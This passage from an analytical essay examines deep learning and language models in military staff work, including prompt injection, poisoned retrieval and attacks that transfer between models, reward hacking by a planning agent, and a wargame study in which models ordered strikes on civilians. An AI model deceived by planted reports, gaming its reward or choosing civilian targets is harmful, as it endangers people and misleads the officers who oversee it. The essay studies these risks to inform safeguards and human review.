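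Willison (2026), a programmer who has followed the problem for years, agreed in June that attacks had become much harder, after a test in which 6,000 attempts had failed. Willison still advised against using the models where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed. Zero successes in 6,000 independent attempts would still be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate of up to 1 in 2,000, and the test provides little evidence about attackers with better methods. Willison's advice would rule out letting a model fire a missile, but not letting it write drafts that an officer can delete before they do harm. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection.

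### Planted facts

A model that resists every hidden instruction can still repeat false information. For example, a false report that a bridging company has moved to the sawmill contains no instruction for the model to reject. It looks like the evidence the staff wants the model to use, so the injection tests barely measure the model's vulnerability to it.

Retrieval software makes such planting easier, since it selects the passages that most resemble the question. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues wrote five false passages to match each target question and added them to a collection of millions. The language models then gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. Wan, Wallace and Klein found in the same year that models were influenced heavily by how closely a passage matched the question, and little by signs that people look for, such as references or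 a neutral tone. Newer models may do better, but they can assess a source's reliability only if the passage or its labels indicate it.

States already publish false material on a large scale. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false stories from Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers. That August NewsGuard tested chatbots on a wider range of false news claims, and they repeated 35 per cent of them, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Over the same year the chatbots had largely stopped declining to answer and begun searching the web more.

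Alyukov and colleagues disputed the more alarming readings of the Pravda result. In their 2025 test, only about 5 per cent of chatbot answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites. They concluded that chatbots used those sites mainly when there were few reliable sources on the subject. The two results differ partly because NewsGuard chose questions about the network's own false stories and phrased some of them to draw those stories out. The 5 per cent figure is probably closer to what a general reader would see. An intelligence staff is at greater risk because it often asks about matters on which there are few sources, such as what arrived at one sawmill that morning. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier.

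### Human staffs and identical models

People also believe planted reports. Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies invented an army group in south-east England, with General George Patton as its supposed commander, to persuade Germany that the main attack would come near Calais. The plan, Operation Fortitude, used dummy landing craft, false radio traffic and double agents. The most successful agent, Juan Pujol, sent the Germans reports from 27 fictitious sub-agents. On 9 June, three days after the landings began, he warned that Normandy was a diversion. The German command kept strong forces near Calais for weeks afterwards, though historians disagree about how much that message contributed.

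As in the case of the two villagers, the German staff treated reports as separate evidence when they all came from one source, British intelligence. This kind of mistake can lead to disaster even when no deep learning is involved.

An enemy can rehearse a deception more easily against a language model than against human commanders. The British could not test Fortitude on a copy of the German high command, so they had to send their stories and then read decoded German messages over many months to learn which ones the Germans believed. An enemy with a copy of a staff's language model can test thousands of versions of a report in a day and send the one that works most often. A language model's output is partly random, so even the best version may not work every time. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models those attacks had fooled, at least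 half worked again.

Faster staff work can also help a deceiver. Pujol's warning passed through several offices before it reached the high command, and anyone along the way could have questioned it. Software can turn a report into an assessment and a draft order within minutes. A staff may be harder to deceive if it uses the saved time to look for contradictions, but if it issues more orders instead, it has fewer chances to notice the deception before troops move.

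Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten headquarters receive the same false report and each has a 20 per cent chance of believing it. If they judge independently, the chance that six or more believe it is 0.6 per cent. If they all rely on identical models that always give the same answer, the chance is 20 per cent, because either all ten believe it or none do. The average number of deceived headquarters is two in both cases, but identical models make it about 30 times as likely that most headquarters are deceived. Real staffs fall between these extremes. Human officers share doctrine, training and reports, as the Germans did in 1944, while copies of a language model may receive different documents or word their answers differently.

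Buying models from several companies gives only limited protection, because an attack that beats one model can also work on others. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model and tried them on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten a weak model, Qwen3 VL, never worked on Opus. An enemy who finds a way to deceive the most resistant model may therefore be able to deceive several weaker ones with little extra effort. Attackers also used one group of nearly identical texts to tell the model that it was in a simulation with a special control panel, and these worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

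One advantage of identical copies is that the defender can correct them all with a single update, whereas retraining the officers of ten headquarters takes weeks. But an update can only fix a weakness that somebody has noticed, and the fix may be incomplete. Later versions of KataGo still lost to new forms of an attack that their developer already knew about.

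## What checks and human review can catch

Updates leave some weaknesses in place, so developers also add checks to catch a model's errors before anyone acts on them. Most checks compare the output with a reference, such as a written limit, a simpler calculation or a source document. They are good at catching impossible, garbled or unsupported outputs, but a plausible falsehood can pass all of them. Catching it then requires independent information and a person with time to use it.

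Suppose the villager's report was planted and there is no bridging company at the sawmill. A language model reads the report and writes that the enemy may cross the river within two days. A planning model then proposes moving an artillery battery to cover the crossing.

### Rules and fallback models

A rule limit is a written condition that a program applies to every output before anyone can act on it. For the artillery plan, the program might check that the battery has enough fuel for the journey, that its guns can reach the crossing, and that the target area is at least 500 metres from every place on the no-strike list. If the plan fails a condition, the program blocks it and shows why. A hidden instruction may change the model's answer, but it cannot change the limit as long as the model has no permission to edit the rules or the data behind them.

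Limits catch impossible and forbidden plans. The plan to cover the crossing passes because it would be sensible if the threat were real. A tighter limit, such as a ban on moving any battery without a second report, would prevent this mistake but would also delay the response to a real attack. Limits also depend on their data, so a 500-metre rule protects a hospital only if the hospital is listed with the right coordinates.

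A fallback is a simpler model or procedure that takes over when the main one fails. If a deep network forecasts how many shells the guns will fire tomorrow, the fallback might be the daily average over the past seven days. Software switches to the average when the forecast is missing, late or outside a set range, so ammunition deliveries continue even if the enemy jams the link to the model.

Engineers use a similar arrangement in flight control, where a simple controller with proven behaviour can take over from a more capable one. This works because instruments can measure when an aircraft is close to its safe limits. No instrument measures how close an assessment is to being wrong, so a headquarters often has no signal telling it when to switch. It could compare the two forecasts and raise an alarm when they differ by more than half. But on the first day of an offensive the seven-day average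 would be far too low, and the alarm would lead staff to doubt the better forecast. If units had reported false consumption figures, both forecasts would be wrong in the same way and there would be no alarm.

### Unfamiliar input and low confidence

An input alarm measures how far a new input lies from the training data. One common method takes the list of numbers *h* that a late layer of the network produces for the input, and compares it with the average list μ for the training examples:

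*d*² = (*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)

Σ measures how much the numbers normally vary, separately and together, so a deviation counts for more where the training examples hardly differ. The software raises an alarm when *d* exceeds a threshold, which developers set according to how many false alarms they will accept on familiar input. If they accept false alarms on 1 per cent of frames, an hour of drone video produces 1,080 of them, although software can merge those from neighbouring frames.

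Such alarms help most with fog, snow, a damaged camera or a new theatre of war. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Maven has changed since then, but an alarm that warned analysts of such conditions would have been useful.

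The alarm can also fail. Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable a picture was gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data. Deception is even harder to detect this way, because a good decoy resembles the real howitzers in the training data and the planted report resembles hundreds of genuine ones.

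With a confidence threshold, analysts review any output for which the model's score falls below a set value. The scores have to be calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. Suppose a detector produces 1,000 detections in a shift. The 700 with the highest scores go straight to the map, and analysts check the other 300. If 97 per cent of the 700 are correct, 21 false detections reach the map unchecked. An army can reduce that number by raising the threshold and employing more analysts.

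This calculation holds only while new input resembles the test data. The image model that reported a triceratops and KataGo, when it had a ring of stones that was bound to be captured, both gave wrong outputs with almost complete confidence, so their errors would have passed any ordinary threshold.

### Source links and a second model

When a summary links each claim to the passage it came from, a reviewer who opens the links can catch invented and exaggerated claims. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang tested four AI search engines and found that about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentences they accompanied. Newer models probably do better, but an officer still cannot assume that a link supports the claim.

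Links do not reveal omissions, because no claim links to a report that the model left out. They are also little help when the source is false. The link behind the sawmill claim, for example, leads to an accurate copy of the planted report.

A second model can check the first one's draft against the sources and find arithmetic errors, contradictions and claims that go beyond the evidence. Suppose that 10 drafts in 100 contain a serious error and the reviewer finds 8 of them, leaving 2. If half of the 10 errors are of a kind that both models miss, as might happen when the reviewer is a copy of the first model, it misses those 5 and one of the other 5, leaving 6.

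The reviewer will also object to some sound drafts. If it objects to 10 per cent of the 90 drafts without serious errors, it raises 9 false objections and at most 8 correct ones. An officer who finds that more than half of the objections are wrong may start to ignore them.

A second model would probably confirm that the assessment based on the planted report follows from the evidence. It would be better to instruct the model to list what nobody has checked yet. The staff might then send a drone to the sawmill and collect evidence that did not come from the enemy.

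### How many alerts a shift can check

Most of these devices pass their doubtful cases to people, whose time is limited. If *a* alerts arrive each hour, each takes *t* minutes to check and *r* reviewers are on shift, the reviewers can check 60*r*/*t* alerts an hour. When more than that arrive, the share that goes unchecked is

1 − 60*r* / (*at*)

In the table's invented example, five reviewers need four minutes for each alert and work without breaks. We assume that 2 per cent of alerts contain a serious error, that a check finds three quarters of these errors, and that unchecked alerts go forward.

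| | Normal tempo | Double tempo |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per hour | 60 | 120 |
| Alerts the reviewers can check per hour | 75 | 75 |
| Share unchecked | 0 | 38 per cent |
| Serious errors arriving per hour | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Serious errors passing per hour | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Doubling the tempo lets through about four times as many errors because the reviewers have little spare capacity even at the normal tempo. The staff could hold the unchecked alerts instead, but the queue would grow by 45 an hour and reach 360 after eight hours. Once the tempo returned to normal, the queue would shrink by only 15 an hour and take a full day to clear. By then, most vehicles in those alerts would have moved.

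The reviewers could also cut each check to two and a half minutes. They would then record a human review of every alert, even if nobody had time to open a second source. Army leaders want a thousand decisions an hour, and checking each one for four minutes would take 67 reviewers, more than three times as many as the team in the exercises had.

Witnesses warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough when AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Claims about particular armies need care, though. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on targets from the Lavender system were probably wrong.

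### Whether people notice wrong advice

Even with enough time, a reviewer may accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts, a tendency called automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, the researchers then gave them advice that was right or wrong at random, said it came from an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer.

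According to the study's statistical model, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more willing to follow its advice. But the figures include changes from wrong to right, and few participants were near the top of the scale for AI background. Participants had also got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often reasonable.

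In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the five easier rounds, where participants could confirm the answer by eye, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Judging by the number of trials, the totals used for these percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and sex, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

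Those rates probably understate the danger, because some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no correct answer to abandon. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the civilians 52 per cent. If their initial answers in the real rounds were equally accurate, the cadets changed about 11 per cent of their correct answers to wrong ones after wrong advice, and the civilians changed about 35 per cent.

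The cadets also paid more attention to evidence about the adviser. They changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers said it had been tested extensively, while this made almost no difference to the civilians. Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment cannot show this because the two groups differed in other ways and took the survey three years apart. The cadets were volunteers who earned a small course credit, and the results may not apply to tired officers on a night shift.

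The experiment did not test whether people notice a threat when the machine gives no alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving a model can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. An analyst who finds one error in 2,000 outputs may be more likely to stop looking than one who finds an error in 20.

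Experiments with language models have found a similar effect. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem in which details in the interview notes changed the answer that a spreadsheet seemed to give. About 84 per cent of those working without AI got it right, compared with 70 per cent of those who could use GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who had also received a short introduction to using it. A current model might solve that problem but will get others wrong, and the experiment suggests that brief training does not necessarily prepare people for such cases.

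People also make the mistake of rejecting correct information from a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that placing a person in front of a machine can create "a false sense of security". The US Navy, for example, tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies it more safely. This example supports automatic control of launches far better than automatic assessment of an enemy's intentions, because engineers can test a launch many times under known conditions but have no comparable test for such an assessment.

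### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Two accidents with the Patriot air defence system during the invasion of Iraq show that automation without deep learning can fail in the same ways. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In the first case, the software matched the Tornado's flight path to written criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British inquiry judged the criteria too broad because they covered such missiles worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq. The aircraft's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so it had a poorer picture of nearby air traffic, and the crew had about a minute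 to decide. In the second case, the software classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

A human check existed in both cases, because the crews could have held their fire. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures, including an organisational practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

The crews also faced far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the main phase of the war and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had misclassified just one flight in a thousand, it would have produced 41 false threats, more than four for every real missile. A deep network with the same error rate would have produced as many. One advantage of the written rules was that investigators could read them after the accident and see which criteria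 were too broad.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven.

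The best-documented problem is an outdated record. According to Just Security, the building was once part of a military base, but between 2013 and 2016 it was given its own fence, three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it as military. Officers at US Central Command reportedly drew up the coordinates from that record without checking it against recent images. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, adds that US analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main database.

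The record was false but plausible, so rules alone would not have caught it. A program that blocked strikes on schools would have allowed this strike, because the database did not list a school there.

A warning about the age of the data could have caught the error, but senior commanders reportedly bypassed such warnings. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites anonymous sources who said the commanders did so for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform.

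AI's role is much less clear. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data tools were to blame. In September Bloomberg reported that the investigators had found that faulty intelligence, old images and excessive use of Maven contributed. The headline of a French account of that report, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, goes further, presenting the AI as the origin of the strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), also citing Bloomberg, says that Maven recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, but this is an outside opinion and does not establish how carefully anyone checked the recommendation.

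American officials said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. The staff may have relied on a check that Palantir did not consider part of its job, and been reassured when Maven gave no warning. The West Point experiment could not measure that kind of error.

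The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and the United States has not officially accepted responsibility. Cohen reports that an independent investigator gave Central Command a report in April. By early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows such a strike, although one official said the investigation was meant to replace it. Until the findings are public, outsiders cannot say how much the old record, the bypassed warnings and the use of Maven each contributed, or whether a staff without AI would have made the same mistake.

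A shortage of reviewers may not have been decisive on its own. Comparing 1,000 targets with recent images, at half an hour each, would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. If the staff chose most of the targets before the war, they could have spread this work over weeks. But the Pentagon had cut jobs and programmes meant to prevent such mistakes. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Pentagon ended a programme in 2025 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one by July 2026.

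Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to automatically compare target records with public services such as Google Maps. This check could well have flagged the school, which had been visible online for years. However, commanders who reportedly bypassed the existing warnings could also bypass a new one, unless the software withheld the target until a named officer had looked at a recent image.

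## Which tasks a deep model can safely be given

Checks catch only some errors and take up people's time, so an army has to decide in advance how much authority each model should have. The evidence on data, computation and deception supports judging each task separately and considering what people do with the model's output. This test is more detailed than the argument for keeping deep learning in the low layers, which sets a single limit on how far along the chain from sensor to order a model can be used.

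### Seven questions and four roles

The test consists of seven questions:

1. Do relevant examples exist?
2. Does the data arrive in a usable form and on time?
3. Can the model run where the staff needs it?
4. Can an enemy influence its input?
5. Does the outcome soon show an error?
6. Can someone undo the error?
7. Is checking the answer cheaper than producing it?

The available examples, data and hardware determine whether a model can do the task. If an enemy can influence the input, the model may perform much worse in war than it did in tests. A model's errors do less harm when feedback is quick, they can be reversed and its output is easy to check, so these conditions determine how much authority it can have.

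A model acts alone if its output takes effect without anyone approving each case. It proposes if a person must accept the output before it takes effect. It criticises if it comments on work by people or other software, and that work stays the same unless a person changes it. Some tasks should not involve a model at all.

The choice between acting alone and proposing depends on costs as well as accuracy. Checking an output is worthwhile if

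*p* × *q* × *L* > *k*

where *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *q* is the share of those errors that a check catches, *L* is the loss from one error and *k* is the cost of one check. Suppose that a detector can turn a drone's camera towards a possible vehicle. It is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and each mistake wastes 20 seconds of filming. An analyst who spends five seconds on each detection would catch 90 per cent of the mistakes. The check saves 0.1 × 0.9 × 20 = 1.8 seconds on average and costs five, so the detector should turn the camera by itself. But if the same detection led directly to the launch of a $500,000 missile, five seconds of checking would save $45,000 on average, before counting anyone the missile might kill.

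An enemy can raise *p*. In the earlier example of a district with 300 decoys, two in three alerts were false. At that rate, checking each detection would save 12 seconds of filming, and even the camera would need an analyst. An army should therefore use the error rate it expects under deception, which is harder to estimate than the rate in ordinary tests.

The table gives rough answers for six tasks. They are judgements, and would differ between armies and wars.

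| | Detecting vehicles | Merging tracks | Forecasting ammunition needs | Drafting courses of action | Warning of an attack | Authorising force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Sensing | Fusion | Planning | Planning | Assessment | Decision |
| Relevant examples | Many, except of rare types | Many | Thousands of reports | Many plans, few results | A handful | Few |
| Data usable and on time | Yes | Mostly | Often incomplete | Partly | Partly | Partly |
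| Runs where needed | Yes, even on a drone | Yes | Yes | At larger headquarters | Yes | Depends on the model |
| Enemy influence on input | Easy | Easy | Costly | Through reports and documents | Easy | Easy |
| Error soon visible | Sometimes | Sometimes | Within days | Rarely | Often too late | Often never |
| Error reversible | Until someone fires | Until someone fires | Mostly | Until the order goes out | Partly | No |
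| Checking cheaper than producing | Yes | For a few tracks | Yes | For feasibility, less so for merit | No | No |
| Role for a deep model | Aim cameras alone, propose targets | Propose identities | Act alone within limits | Propose and criticise | Criticise | Stay out |

### Detecting vehicles and merging tracks

Deep learning has its clearest advantage in detection, because classical methods do poorly on raw pixels. A written rule such as "report anything hotter than its surroundings" may work at sea but fails among sun-warmed rocks. Analysts were more accurate than Maven in Pentagon figures published in 2024, but 100 drones flying around the clock would need 100 analysts on every shift just to watch the screens. A detector lets a smaller team review the frames where it proposes targets, though someone still has to sample the frames where it found nothing.

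Classical methods are stronger at merging tracks. A track is a series of position reports that software attributes to one moving object. If two radars each report a track, the software has to decide whether they show one aircraft or two. Suppose that each radar's position error has a standard deviation of 150 metres in each of two directions. The difference between two reports of the same aircraft then has a variance of 2 × 150² = 45,000 square metres in each direction. For reports *s* metres apart, the software calculates

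*d*² = *s*² / 45,000

which exceeds 9.2 only once in 100 times if both radars see the same aircraft. Reports 400 metres apart give 3.6, so the software merges them. Reports 1,000 metres apart give 22, so it keeps them separate.

This formula needs no training examples, and an engineer can see why it merged two tracks. It has trouble when several aircraft fly close together, and a deep network can then help by comparing the shapes of the radar echoes and proposing which aircraft is which. Simple rules can reject impossible results, such as a tank moving at 200 kilometres an hour. Without software, a staff can sort out a few doubtful tracks but not hundreds.

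A mistake in merging can have fatal results several layers higher. Fisher and Kingma argued in 2001 that such a mistake may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner. Two ships had given the airliner different track numbers. The software merged the tracks, kept one number and reused the other for a distant warplane that was descending. When the captain asked about the airliner's old number, the crew may have given him the warplane's movements.

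### Forecasting ammunition needs

A model can do most ammunition forecasting alone, although the task belongs to the planning layer. A battery's next stock report shows within a day or two whether the forecast was wrong, and a truck with surplus shells can go to another unit. An enemy could distort the forecast by staging attacks that make the guns fire more, but it would lose troops and use up ammunition. The greatest weakness is the data, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found scattered across unit spreadsheets and slides.

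Either pretrained table models or boosted trees could forecast shell consumption, though the pretrained models now modestly outperform boosted trees on tables of this size. A language model can read the spreadsheets. A fixed allowance of shells per gun per day is cruder but makes a good fallback. The software also needs the plan as an input, because staff officers may know that an offensive begins tomorrow, which past consumption doesn't show.

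The forecast should give a range, because running out is worse than having too much. If one missing shell does as much harm as *c* spare ones, the best delivery *Q* is the amount for which

P(need > *Q*) = 1 / (1 + *c*)

Suppose the model predicts that a battery will need 400 shells in a day, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 100. If *c*, the harm of being one shell short relative to having one left over, is 9, the battery should run short only one day in ten, so it should receive 528 shells. A commander has to set *c*, because it cannot be estimated from consumption records, and should raise it before an expected attack. The software can then order routine deliveries automatically and refer an order to a person when it differs from the recent average by more than, for example, 30 per cent.

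### Drafting courses of action

Since 2018, language models have changed the answer more for drafting plans than for the other five tasks. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that began in March 2025 with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. Thunderforge uses language models to draft operations plans and test them in automated wargames, at first for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

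A draft can save time even if many drafts are bad, as long as officers can recognise the bad ones quickly. Suppose that an officer needs six hours to write a plan and one hour to check a draft, and has to rewrite a share *r* of the drafts from scratch. The average saving in hours is

6 − 1 − 6*r*

If 30 per cent of the drafts are useless, the officer still saves 3.2 hours per plan. The model stops saving time only when more than five drafts in six are useless.

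That reasoning depends on the one-hour check. Officers can quickly check whether a plan is feasible, such as whether there is enough fuel and the bridges can carry the tanks, but they can't easily tell whether it is the best plan. An officer who reads three drafts from the model may never think of a fourth option. A staff can reduce this risk by sketching its own ideas before reading the model's.

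Other software covers only part of the work. An optimisation program can allocate aircraft but can't write the plan that uses them, and a rule-based template can flag a missing paragraph but can't identify a weak idea. A staff working unaided may have much better knowledge of the ground and the subordinate commanders than is built into any model, but often has time to develop only two or three options.

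Officers can also use a model to look for flaws in a plan they have written. If it finds none, the staff still has its own plan. A useful model would flag, for example, that a plan to cover a river crossing relies entirely on one second-hand report. However, the model may raise false objections, and officers may check their own work less carefully.

Planners trained by reinforcement learning call for more caution, because they may raise their training score in ways that nobody intended. Eckersley describes a boat-racing game in which an agent circled to collect bonus points and never finished the race. A planner rewarded for destroying enemy vehicles could similarly send forces after vehicles while the enemy took a bridge that mattered more. Officers would probably notice such a crude mistake, but a subtler one could look like a bold plan.

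### Warning of an attack

Because attacks are rare, even an accurate model's warnings are hard to use. Suppose an attack comes once in ten years, and a model raises the alarm on 90 per cent of attack days and 1 per cent of quiet days. In ten years it would raise about 36 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 40 would be real.

The developer can measure the false-alarm rate accurately on thousands of quiet days, but there are too few attacks to verify the 90 per cent detection rate. If the developer makes the model less sensitive, the test results will show fewer false alarms, but any increase in missed attacks may stay hidden until an attack happens.

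Other methods have this problem too. A Bayesian network at least shows which estimates a warning depends on. Rule-based lists of warning signs are easy to understand, but easy to evade once an enemy learns them. People also get used to false alarms. Israel partly mobilised in the spring of 1973 for an attack that did not come. In October, its military intelligence dismissed Egyptian preparations as an exercise until a few hours before the war began.

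In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system, which did not use deep learning, reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles. He used knowledge of the enemy that the system lacked, and he had a few minutes to think.

A deep model can still be useful for directing staff's attention rather than warning of an attack. It could flag a rail yard that looks different from last month and suggest another satellite picture. It could also help staff check their assessment by listing the signs they should expect if a military exercise were cover for an attack. A mistaken suggestion wastes an hour of satellite time, whereas a false warning that leads one country to mobilise may cause its neighbour to do the same.

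### Authorising force

Authorising force means giving the final approval for an attack. An enemy has strong reason to manipulate the evidence, nobody can undo the result, and an army may never learn whom it hit. Checking the decision takes as much judgement as making it. These problems remain if a boosted tree replaces the deep network.

Rule-based systems have a limited place in missile defence, where a person would often be too slow and a missile's flight path is distinctive. Even there they carry risk, as when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Human staffs also make serious mistakes, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz. But investigators can question a commander about what they knew, and a commander can refuse an attack for a reason that nobody wrote into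 a program.

One possible exception is a model that can delay an attack but never start one. Before a planned strike, it might compare the target record with recent images and hold the order if it finds a playground. An enemy could exploit this by painting playgrounds on military buildings, but a person would then look at the image and could still approve the strike. Such a delay would be more dangerous in missile defence, where a few seconds could lead to the loss of a ship.

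In 2025 Drinkall tested how language models behave when they control the use of force. Each model played 30 simulations of an air conflict set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. In each simulation, one model played all six fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country each turn from a list of 30. The list included diplomacy, cyber operations and strikes on military targets. It also included five strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets, such as a power station or port, which serve both civilians and the military.

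| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67 per cent | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About 33 per cent | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17 per cent | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Deliberate attacks on civilian sites break the principle of distinction in the laws of war, and all three models ordered some. Only the gap between Llama and Gemini in the number of civilian strikes was statistically clear. The region made little difference to civilian strikes. Drinkall assigned civilian casualties to each civilian or dual-use strike based on past attacks, and the average per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

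Civilian strikes were rare. Each simulation allowed up to 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 actions, so Gemini chose a civilian target at most about once in 280 possible actions. But the strikes were clustered. For all three models, simulations with any civilian strikes averaged about five each. A short test could easily miss this behaviour. Three simulations with Gemini would have had a 58 per cent chance of producing no civilian strikes.

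Newer models have replaced all three, and the experiment had no human players for comparison. The models also had full control, so the results are better evidence about letting a model act alone than about using it as an adviser. They are still relevant to advisory use because Scale AI built its planning model, Defense Llama, on an earlier version of Llama 3, and further training may not have removed these tendencies.

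A simple rule that deleted the five civilian options from the list would have reduced the number of civilian strikes to zero. It would have left about 15 dual-use strikes per simulation, each of which requires someone to weigh the military gain against the harm to civilians. The rule also works only when civilian targets are labelled correctly, and the American database did not label the school at Minab correctly.

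### Rules on human control

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." American policy is less strict. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials do have to review most such weapons before development and again before use. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that even the term "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning.

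The directive covers weapons. Software that only recommends targets, as Maven does, mostly falls outside it, however much its users rely on the recommendations.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a more detailed draft law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The military would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Recording a deep network's input and output is easy, but its logic consists of millions of weights, so the record-keeping requirement could be difficult to meet. The draft would also have the Pentagon's operational test office test systems against "adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon's budget request that year cut the office's funding by two thirds.

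The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, and it leaves open how much AI may contribute to the warning that prompts a launch decision. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a nuclear decision. A 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese presidents covered only the decision itself. Petrov's case supports the broader version, because a leader who has ten minutes to respond to a false warning has only limited control over the decision.

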